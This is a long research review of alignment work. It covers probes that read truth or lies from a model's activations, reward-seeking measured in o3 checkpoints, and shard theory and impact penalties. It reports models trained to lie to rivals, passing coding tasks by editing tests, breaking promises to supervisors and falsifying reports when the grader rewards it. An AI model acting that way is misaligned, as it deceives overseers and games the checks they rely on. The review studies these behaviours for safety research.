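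The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve this by giving 0.5 to everything, so the researchers add a confidence loss, which is small only if at least one probability is close to 0. If *p*⁺ is 0.9 and *p*⁻ is 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04, a total of 0.05. If both are 0.5, the losses are 0 and 0.25, a total five times as large. To get an answer, the researchers average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. In the first case the average is 0.85, so the answer is yes.

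Training does not determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". A probe that gives 1 to every true text and 0 to every false one has a loss of zero, and so does a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test data and kept the more accurate one, so a probe that was right 40% of the time counted as right 60% of the time, and no probe could score below 50%.

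They suggested that conjunctions could determine, without labels, which end of the probe's scale means "true". Two claims joined by "and" are both true less often than either one is, so conjunctions offer a clue. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang later used them this way in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

The choice of questions also depended on labels. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was right equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS does worse without this balance. Someone with only unlabelled questions couldn't check whether their dataset was balanced.

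### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and questions about short passages. They compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly, without worked examples, and adjusting the cut-off so that it gives each answer half the time. One model had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out of the averages. CCS was right 71.2% of the time and prompting 67.2%. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

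The average results conceal large differences between models. On T5, CCS scored 71.5% and prompting 58.8%, but on RoBERTa CCS scored slightly lower than prompting, at 62.1% compared with 64.3%. CCS was also about half as sensitive as prompting to how the prompt was worded. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, which suggests that it detected something more general than the tone of a review.

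In the test closest to ELK, Burns and colleagues tried to make models answer falsely by putting some wrongly answered questions before each new one. They expected a model to imitate the wrong answers even if it could have answered correctly. Most of the models answered about as well as before, but the UnifiedQA model's accuracy when prompted fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

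This apparent gap between what a model says and what it knows may have another explanation. According to a footnote, correctly answered questions in the same position had a similar effect, so the model may have answered badly because the prompt was unusual, without imitating anything. The result also depended on where in the network the activations came from. With activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half that produces its output, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as far as prompting's did.

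### Did logical consistency do the work?

Burns and colleagues' own results gave a reason to doubt their theory that a search for consistency finds truth because few other features share truth's logical structure. They also took the difference between the activations for the two halves of each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This method has no consistency loss, yet it was right 70.1% of the time, and another clustering method was right 70.2%.

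The researcher Scott Emmons pointed to these figures in 2023 and argued that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the method's success. Given pairs of texts that differ only in their answer, an ordinary method finds a direction nearly as good as the one found with the new losses, which add about one percentage point.

Emmons also noted that PCA on these differences isn't completely blind to consistency. Suppose a direction gives a score of *x* to the "Yes" text and *y* to the "No" text, and both scores average zero after normalisation. PCA picks the direction that maximises

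average of (*x* − *y*)² = average of *x*² + average of *y*² − 2 × average of *xy*

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term helps when *x* and *y* have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. The similar results show that a method can get most of the benefit without being designed around the logic of truth, but consistency may still matter.

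Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued against the theory more directly in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They proved that a probe can reach zero loss while tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of words. It would give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text if the number is even, and the reverse if it is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the total loss is zero. But this probe would deny that cats are mammals, because "Are cats mammals?" has three words.

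Their second theorem shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, has a counterpart that gives whatever answers we like and has exactly the same loss. This requires a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally favours low probabilities. To construct the counterpart, we replace each probability with 1 minus that probability wherever we want a different answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, so their sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9 and is still 0.1 away from 1.

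The theorems don't show that a linear probe on real activations could express all these classifications. A network may have no direction that corresponds to counting words, for example. If truth were the only consistent feature that a linear probe could reach, CCS would still find it. Whether other such features exist depends on the network, so Farquhar and colleagues gave CCS other features to find.

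### Bananas, sheds and Alice

The first experiment added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest, then trained probes on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. CCS and the clustering methods were good at telling positive reviews from negative ones with the ordinary prompts, but did no better than chance with the extra words. The clustering methods sorted the prompts by their last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some of them perfectly. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the information about them had not disappeared.

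Readers of a companion essay by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues found this puzzling. Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same extra word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both halves the same probability and have a high consistency loss. Discussion of the essay led to the explanation that the probe detects a combination, such as "positive" with "Banana" or "negative" with "Shed". Normalisation removes the direction for "positive" against "negative", but the network apparently has a separate direction for the combination. If networks represent many combinations like this, many features could pass the consistency test.

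Adding bananas to a dataset is unrealistic, so the next experiment added an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had randomly set to positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion but did badly at predicting whether the review itself was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text, rather than representing her beliefs.

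A third experiment avoids that explanation. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering several examples correctly but deliberately giving wrong answers when the topic was a company, out of dislike for capitalism. The prompt ended before Alice answered the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. The clustering methods mostly still gave the right topic.

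This is a small version of the human simulator, the ELK reporter that predicts what a person would believe. The error is obvious to us because Alice is a character in a prompt we wrote. But the probe was trained to minimise the same loss as any other CCS probe, and its good performance on other topics did not reveal the error.

Even ordinary prompts affected the probe's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, CCS on Chinchilla became more accurate when the prompt described a professor who interprets every question literally. If the probe had found what the model knows, this description shouldn't have made much difference. A user who didn't have the right answers couldn't tell which prompt made the probe more accurate.

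Farquhar and colleagues also tried to get contrast-consistent search (CCS) to recover the beliefs of people with a particular political stance, but found only inconsistent and inaccurate predictors. They thought the model might have been too weak or the code faulty, and mostly kept their original view despite this result. Their experiments show that CCS can follow a prominent feature other than truth, but not how often this happens in unaltered data.

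### What Burns had left open

Burns had anticipated part of this criticism. The essay for alignment researchers, published with the CCS paper, lists several things that the results did not show:

- that future models will represent truth simply when people don't know the answer,
- that current models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense,
- that CCS can distinguish a model's beliefs from what a person would say,
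- that it can recover knowledge beyond human knowledge,
- that it can catch a model that is actively deceiving people, or
- that it is ready for practical use.

The third item is the central difficulty of ELK. Burns guessed that language models at the time might have a feature for what a person would call true but no separate feature for what the model itself took to be true. If so, a successful CCS probe would have been a human simulator, because it could only have found the first feature.

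Burns hoped that a more capable model would have only a few truth-like features. Researchers could then find them all with something like CCS, and would need only a little more evidence to pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubted both steps. Representing the beliefs of different cultures, political groups and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. A very capable model might also represent the views of other capable AI systems, which would be hard to tell from its own.

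Nobody has counted these features, so the dispute is still open. But Farquhar and colleagues report that even in ordinary data there was more than one candidate, because Fabien Roger had built several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. These probes might read the same information from different activations, or they might give different answers on harder questions.

In their essay, Farquhar and colleagues put the probability that CCS was unlikely to help directly with alignment at more than 95%, and at 70% for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They said they would change their minds if, for example, there were an objective way to tell whether the features a method recovered included the model's own knowledge. The original CCS paper measured accuracy against human answers, so a method that recovered the beliefs of a simulated person who agreed with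 those answers would score just as well as one that recovered the model's own knowledge.

### Training with labels

One response is to train the probe on some labeled statements instead of without supervision. This makes the target clearer, but people can label only statements whose truth they can judge, which brings back the ELK report's original problem. Whether this works depends on how the probe generalizes to statements they can't judge.

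Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built a test for this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They finetuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 finetuned models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 12 + 25 = 47 and rejects 12 + 25 = 37.

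The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts, the right answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe can fit the training data equally well by tracking the truth or by tracking the model's output. Similarly, the direct translator and the human simulator in the ELK report both fit the same training data. On Bob's prompts, the right answer and the model's output can differ, so testing there shows which one a probe tracks.

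Mallen and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. The best method, a probe trained on labelled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

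They also made the test harder by training only on Alice's easiest questions and testing on Bob's hardest. The same method then scored 0.79. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87, so the method recovered about 75% of the gap between them. This is good evidence that a model can carry the right answer in its activations while giving a wrong one, and that a simple probe can find it.

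CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on the same easy questions. In theory, its advantage is that it can also train on hard questions that nobody can label. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the data, including Bob's, the figure fell to 15%. They concluded that CCS and the similar PCA method don't benefit directly from being unsupervised.

The two methods were more predictable than labelled probes. If a CCS probe worked well on Alice's easy questions, it usually worked on Bob's hard ones too. Labelled probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes switched to tracking the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed using the earliest layer at which a probe does nearly as well as at the best layer. This rule needs no examples of untruthful answers.

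The results may be weaker outside the experiment. The researchers added Bob's mistakes by finetuning, after the models had learned the right answers from ordinary text. The prompts also had a uniform style. When Mallen and colleagues used at least ten styles with one model, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share recovered by the labelled probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

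### When truth and the expected answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly the ambiguity in Alice's prompts can mislead someone using a probe to watch for deception. The experiment is a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the secret number and a rival the other number. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to every rival in the test.

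A probe trained on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, using last-layer activations, which means it ranked the answers almost perfectly backwards. A second probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true number. An overseer who had only the first probe might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes.

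With allies, the true number and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With rivals they are always opposite, so a probe that scores 0.006 for truth must score 0.994 for the answer the game calls for. Jayabahu calls this situation "perfect aliasing".

The comparison between the two probes isn't entirely fair, because the second was trained on about twice as many examples, including some labelled lies. The prompt also stated the number, so the successful probe might have been reading a copy of it. When the model had to infer the number, none of the training methods produced reliable deception, so Jayabahu couldn't test that case properly.

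Another of Jayabahu's results is harder to dismiss. Two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986. Testing the probes on honest conversations would not have distinguished them.

Jayabahu's remedy is to train on examples where the truth and the expected answer differ. This is sensible for building a monitor, but it requires someone to know the truth in cases where the model lies. In the ELK report's vault example, the worrying cases are those where nobody knows what happened to the diamond.

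### Role-play and compliance

A probe can also track features that nobody thought to separate from truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing probes could recognise falsehoods from a model playing a role. They collected 8,916 responses from three models that answered as themselves or as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's consistent answers as a normal assistant.

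On these responses, most of the eight earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer came with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and every false one with an instruction to play a character, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the instruction. The researchers therefore placed both answers after the same character instruction, so that only the answers differed.

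They also built tests in which truth conflicts with some other feature. In the compliance test, the model must give its answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer, "(13)", breaks this rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. Some of the results for Llama follow.

| What the training examples contained | Different instructions | Same character instruction | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
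| True and false statements about cities and translations, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Stories in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same request | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with an order to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

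The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its training data include questions where following the instruction requires giving the wrong answer. The other probes in the table were trained only on examples where honesty and obedience coincided, and most of the time they ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction above a correct answer that did not.

The perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the training data with that problem in mind. The score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the new probe had not trained on any of them. Its method also depends on its builders knowing what to rule out. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the compliance test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character instruction. Some other feature must have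 caused the low score, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know which.

### Different kinds of lies

The kind of lie a probe is trained on also matters. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on examples that included inventions, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of deception. No single type of lie was the best training material overall, and a mixture of all three was not the best choice for any test. More complicated probes only occasionally outperformed a simple linear one.

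Results varied greatly between tests. On Mistral Small 3.1, a linear probe scored up to 0.84 when the model was trying to convince a user of something false about itself, such as being human. It scored only 0.13 or 0.14 when the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Most of the other probes also scored far below chance on these denials, so they usually gave false denials higher honesty scores than true answers.

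Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to how it represents a simple invention. Their probes might instead have picked up on something that occurs alongside honesty in the training data, such as a cautious or obedient tone, which a refusal to discuss weapons would also have. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The effect was also weaker in Gemma 2 27B, where a linear probe scored 0.35.

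Moustafa and colleagues trained another probe on half of the examples from each test and tried it on the other half, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. It scored at least 0.94 on the false denials in Mistral Small, so the activations contained enough information for a probe to do very well when trained on correctly labelled examples of the same kind of lie. The low scores therefore look like a failure to generalise from one kind of lie to another, and ELK needs probes that can do this.

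### Keeping the aim without the probe

The other descendant of CCS still aims to do without human labels but no longer looks for a direction in the activations. In the 2025 paper *Unsupervised Elicitation*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, including Wen, Ankner and Burns, introduced an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. A language model labels a set of examples itself, and the researchers then finetune the model on those labels.

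The algorithm looks for labels that fit together. For each example, it hides the label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records how likely the model finds the hidden label. The main part of the score is

sum over *i* of log *P*(label *i*, given example *i* and all the other labelled examples)

If most sums in a set are labelled correctly, a model that can add will assign a higher probability to a correct label for the next sum than to a wrong one. The score also includes a logical constraint much like the one in CCS. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right. Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm changes one label at a time and decides whether to keep each change based on its effect on the score.

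With Llama 3 models, this method did about as well as finetuning on the datasets' own labels at checking maths answers, spotting common misconceptions and judging which of two responses is more helpful. It did better than finetuning on labels from crowdworkers. Wen and colleagues also used it to train a chat assistant from Claude 3.5 Haiku's base model, and a separate model used to judge responses rated this assistant higher than one trained with human supervision.

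These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but they leave open the question that made CCS interesting for ELK. In 2022, Burns and colleagues avoided methods that relied on a model's outputs, because a model trained to imitate people may repeat their errors. The new algorithm relies entirely on the model's predictions of labels. Labels that record what experts believe could be just as coherent as labels that record the truth. Success on common misconceptions shows that the model isn't just repeating popular errors. But people wrote the answer key, so the test can't detect a model that simulates well-informed people.

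Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm can't find a concept that isn't prominent in the model. If someone happens to prefer poems about the sun, for example, the algorithm does no better than chance at identifying that preference. The banana experiment showed that CCS also has the weakness of depending on a concept's prominence.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of these methods for the same weakness. They argue that the usual test datasets are too easy because truth is the most prominent feature, the right answers are balanced, and every question has an answer the model can give. For each property, they built datasets without it, and no method worked reliably on any of the three challenges. This included methods that train on easy labelled questions in the hope of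 generalising to hard ones. Combining these with unsupervised methods helped only partly.

After 2022, both lines of work encountered the problem that the ELK report had illustrated with an imaginary vault. In the experiments, the unwanted reporter tracked a character's opinion, the model's next answer or obedience to an instruction. It was rarely a full simulation of a human observer, and researchers could catch it because they knew the right answers. Tests like these still cannot address the ELK report's worst case, in which nobody knows the right answers.

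### Content and dependence

CCS and ELK are only weakly linked in content. They share the goal of reading knowledge from inside a model instead of trusting its output, but the CCS procedure uses none of ELK's more distinctive ideas. It needs contrast pairs, averages and two rules from elementary logic, and someone could follow it without having heard of a direct translator or a human simulator. The ELK report had already considered consistency checks and warned that a bad reporter might learn to look consistent.

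CCS relies on ELK's assumptions for some uses but not others. To answer ordinary questions accurately, it needs the model to have some prominent feature that matches the right answers. A representation of what people believe would be enough, so this use doesn't require the model to know anything it doesn't report. CCS depends even less on Burns's theory that consistency singles out truth, since clustering works nearly as well.

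CCS could reveal what a model knows and people don't only if both of ELK's assumptions held: the model contains the information, and some of it can be translated into human terms. CCS would also need the model's knowledge to be more prominent than every rival feature, or a way to recognise it among them, and the experiments give little reason to expect either.

Labelled probes contain almost nothing specific to ELK. The method is older than the ELK report, and its definition does not refer to hidden knowledge. Mallen and colleagues took their question and their test from ELK, but they could have trained the same probes without it.

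How much labelled probes rely on ELK's assumptions also varies with their use. A company that wants to flag one familiar kind of lie can train a probe on labelled examples of that lie, which requires little more than a usable direction. A probe meant to go beyond human knowledge needs ELK's two assumptions to hold, and it must also generalise as a direct translator would. Experiments with quirky models show that a probe can generalise this way when the truth is already well represented and the lies are simple.

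## Evidence that tests the three theories directly

To test shard theory, we need a result that the theory and its rivals predict differently. The claim that reward is not the optimization target comes closest to offering one. Suppose a trained model learns something new about what earns reward, but nothing new about what people want. Its behaviour should change if its goal is reward, and stay much the same if training gave it other goals.

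### Changing what a model believes about its grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to score well with the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two motives by changing models' beliefs. They finetuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented blog posts, memos and news articles saying that the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as the model's users, preferred the opposite. They finetuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped, then gave both copies the same tasks.

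Most of the preferences concerned trivial points of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Suppose a model uses double quotes in 80% of its programs when it believes the grader likes them and users don't, and in 30% when it believes the reverse. Højmark and colleagues measure the grader's influence relative to users' by the difference in log-odds between the two rates, where the log-odds of a rate *R* are ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). Here the difference is 1.39 − (−0.85), or about 2.2, so the grader has more influence. A difference of zero would mean that the two had equal influence. Log-odds are useful because a habit that already appears in 98% of programs has little room to become more common.

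The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might take that for a test and act accordingly. The documents never showed AI models following the grader, since a model could have imitated them. The conflict between authorities was also necessary. In early trials with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

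To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. It did worse with the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the extra training may not have fully reversed this.

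They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to increase capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so a general increase in responsiveness to documents about authorities does not fully explain the shift towards the grader. The shift was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on some others, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

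A further experiment tested whether the model would break a promise, which has higher stakes than its use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, it broke the promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%. In log-odds, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 at the early checkpoint to 4.2 at the late one.

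The late checkpoint had broken promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

Models that had learned to cheat gave similar results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks until it passed by editing the tests. On one style preference, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood's researchers had already thought that the training had affected Kimi less, so the smaller rise mildly supports the measure.

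Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used linear probes on its model Claude Fable 5 and found that the model represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to cheat on. This difference grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned. A technique that shard theory helped inspire has therefore produced evidence of a motive that one of the theory's main essays led readers not to expect.

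### What the claim ruled out

A defender of shard theory can reply that "Reward is not the optimization target" was about what training guarantees. On this reading, Turner was correcting the assumption that an agent trained on reward must want reward. The agent might come to want it, but anyone who claims this would have to explain how. Højmark and colleagues accept part of this. They cite Turner for the point that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, and they count a model as reward-seeking only if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

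The theory can also explain this. Turner's rubbish-collecting robot had no thoughts about its reward button for training to strengthen, but o3 had been trained on text about graders before its reinforcement learning began. If thoughts about what the grader would accept sometimes arose and led to a better score, the reward would strengthen them. Turner conceded this exception in 2025.

This reply preserves the mechanism but weakens the forecast. The essay was reassuring because it suggested that trained agents generally would not put reward first. If the claim is only that they need not, no single reward-seeking model can refute it, and developers have less reason to feel reassured.

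The o3 results also don't quite show that the model values reward above everything else, because Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it for some further purpose, such as avoiding retraining. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks.

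Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on context, so that a model might reason about graders when it writes code and about pleasing the user when it chats. A shard theorist would say such a model has a grader shard. The uneven results across coding tasks fit that account, since an agent with reward as its only fixed goal should follow the grader on every task. However, the researchers suggest that models may not have recalled the documents during some tasks, which would also produce uneven results.

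Other evidence suggests that this kind of training doesn't always have the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This fits the modest reading of Turner's claim, but the null result is hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work, and warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the method needs adjusting. Their own positive result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks.

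Together, the two studies are evidence against a confident prediction that language models will not learn to seek reward, but they don't count much against shard theory's account of how reward shapes a network, which allows for both outcomes.

### When training favours reward-seeking

If reward-seeking appears in some training runs and not in others, a useful theory should predict which runs will produce it. According to shard theory, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, but this doesn't predict which of several competing computations will dominate. Researchers have begun to study this competition mathematically.

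Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, start with a formula from evolutionary biology called the Price equation. Let *s* be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that output's probability. If the score of each output is fixed, then

change in the average trait = covariance of ω and *s*

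Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of these answers 1.2 times as likely. The other answers must become 0.95 times as likely for the probabilities to add up to 1. Flattering answers now make up 24% of the total, and the covariance is 0.04. This can happen even if flattery was not part of the reward, as long as flattering answers tended to be the ones that training reinforced.

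Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model (half a billion parameters) that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the model earned reward only for correct answers. When at least half the hints in training were right, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The formula closely tracked this change.

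The formula's accuracy is no evidence for shard theory, because the equation follows from the definition of an average and holds whatever a model's goals are. The arithmetic result is more relevant. Turner had argued that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In this experiment, the model learned to follow a hint instead of doing the sum, even though the hint was right only half the time. But the model was weak and may have found hints easier than sums. A shard theorist would expect a model to learn this kind of proxy, but so would anyone familiar with goal misgeneralisation.

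*Physics of RL* applies the idea of selection to reward-seeking. Its toy model divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. For example, 1% of attempts might involve such reasoning and earn an average reward of 0.9, while the rest average 0.6. If each round of training multiplies each group's share by its average reward, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%, the share that involves reasoning about reward grows from 1% to about 1.5% after one round and to more than half after 12.

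In practice both kinds of attempt would improve with training, so the toy model also includes how quickly each improves and how much practice on one task helps with another. Reasoning about reward can win because it starts with an advantage or because it improves faster.

The number of different training tasks matters because a trick for one game gets practice only in that game, while a habit of asking what the grader wants could get practice in every task. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if there are enough tasks. This expresses mathematically the critics' objection that fewer stand-ins for reward remain as training covers more tasks.

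The conclusion assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as other skills do. Readers of the essay questioned both assumptions. One pointed out that reasoning about reward takes effort, so a system might do better to spend that effort on the task. Arithmetic, which has nothing to do with seeking reward, also transfers well between tasks. The essay proposes testing the model on small systems where researchers can set each advantage by hand.

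In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues generalised this approach into a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition and tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, because most of the debate had been qualitative. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

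If that prediction holds for large models, the modest reading of Turner's claim would still be true, since training wouldn't guarantee reward-seeking. But it would matter less, because developers who train on increasingly varied tasks would be making reward-seeking more likely. Researchers could check the prediction by training copies of one model with equal computation, some on ten kinds of task and others on a thousand, then applying the test that Højmark's team used.

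### Coherent agents and a definition of a shard

Some critics accept shard theory as a description of today's models but not of more capable ones. They argue that people and current AI systems seldom treat reward as their goal partly because their intelligence is limited. A smarter system could form an accurate, abstract concept of reward and start to pursue reward itself. It could also notice that its goals conflict, reason about which should take priority, and then act much more like an agent with a single goal.

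According to shard theory itself, shards that pursue goals strategically gain control over time, so the theory may predict the same outcome. In that case, it would describe a stage that agents pass through, and its supporters would need to say how long the stage lasts. The o3 results are relevant to the first half of the criticism, because the model acquired a usable concept of the grader and acted on it, but they don't show goals merging. To test for that, researchers would need to give a model conflicting goals and check whether more reasoning makes its choices across situations fit a single ranking better.

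Testing the theory's central claim also requires a precise definition of a shard, which the programme lacked. Pope and Turner defined a shard as computations that the context activates and that similar past rewards produced. A later proposal tries to make this definition measurable. Each step of reinforcement learning changes a network's weights slightly, and researchers can record each change as a list of numbers. They could then use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds each list from a few recurring patterns, to find groups of similar changes. Each recurring pattern would be a candidate shard.

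If an agent learns to collect both keys and gems, successes with keys might change its weights in one recurring way and successes with gems in another. Researchers could subtract the key pattern from the trained network and test whether the agent stops pursuing keys but still collects gems. Shard theory would be much less plausible if no such patterns existed, or if removing any of them damaged all of the agent's behaviour equally. Finding patterns would prove little on its own, because a sparse autoencoder will find some in almost any data.

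The proposal came without an experiment. A list with one entry for every weight in a language model is far longer than the lists of activations researchers usually analyse, so they might have to study a small part of the network or compress the changes first. The definition is also one of several that would fit Pope and Turner's words, so shard theorists might choose another if the experiment failed. To prevent this, they would have to commit to one definition before seeing the result.

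### AUP in gridworlds and SafeLife

AUP's experimental record is older and smaller. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues used five tiny worlds, each built around a different mistake:

- pushing a crate into a corner, from which the agent can't retrieve it,
- bumping into a person,
- disabling an off-switch,
- rescuing an object and then undoing the rescue, and
- interfering with a process that the agent should leave alone.

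AUP avoided all five. Relative reachability, which penalises only losses of options, let the agent disable the off-switch.

Turner and two colleagues then tested AUP in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow, move and die by simple rules, so one careless step can destroy a distant pattern. The agent earned reward for tasks such as building certain patterns or removing others, and nobody told it which existing patterns to protect. The levels were too large for exact calculations of what the agent could achieve, so it had to learn estimates. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, AUP completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary agent caused, with a modest loss in performance.

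AUP worked with only one random goal, which is good evidence that abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together, as AUP assumes. This result is weaker evidence for Turner's concept of impact, because SafeLife measures side effects by how much the agent disturbs existing patterns, which is a kind of physical change. An agent with a random goal based on what it sees has a reason to leave its surroundings alone, so it would do well on this measure even if impact were simply physical change.

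A better test of the concept would include both Turner's bomb in the desert and the opposite case, such as a changed password, where almost nothing moves but someone loses access to everything they own. If AUP penalized the password change but not the bomb, it would be tracking what Turner said it should track.

No one seems to have published a trial of the original AUP penalty on a language-model agent. Such a trial would need estimates of how each action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which language-model agents usually lack. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a closely related method, but it allows other kinds of score in place of attainable utility. If those scores work, that will support comparing each action with a safe default, but it will provide little evidence about whether impact consists of changes in what agents can achieve.

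### Progress on eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers can make progress on a problem such as ELK by solving a restricted version, showing that a whole family of solutions must fail, proving that no solution exists, or finding an easier problem whose solution would serve the same purpose. Experiments can also support ELK's two assumptions, that models have information they don't report and that this information can be translated into human terms. The probes that recovered correct answers from "quirky" models support both assumptions in simple cases, but they don't solve the problem in ARC's worst case.

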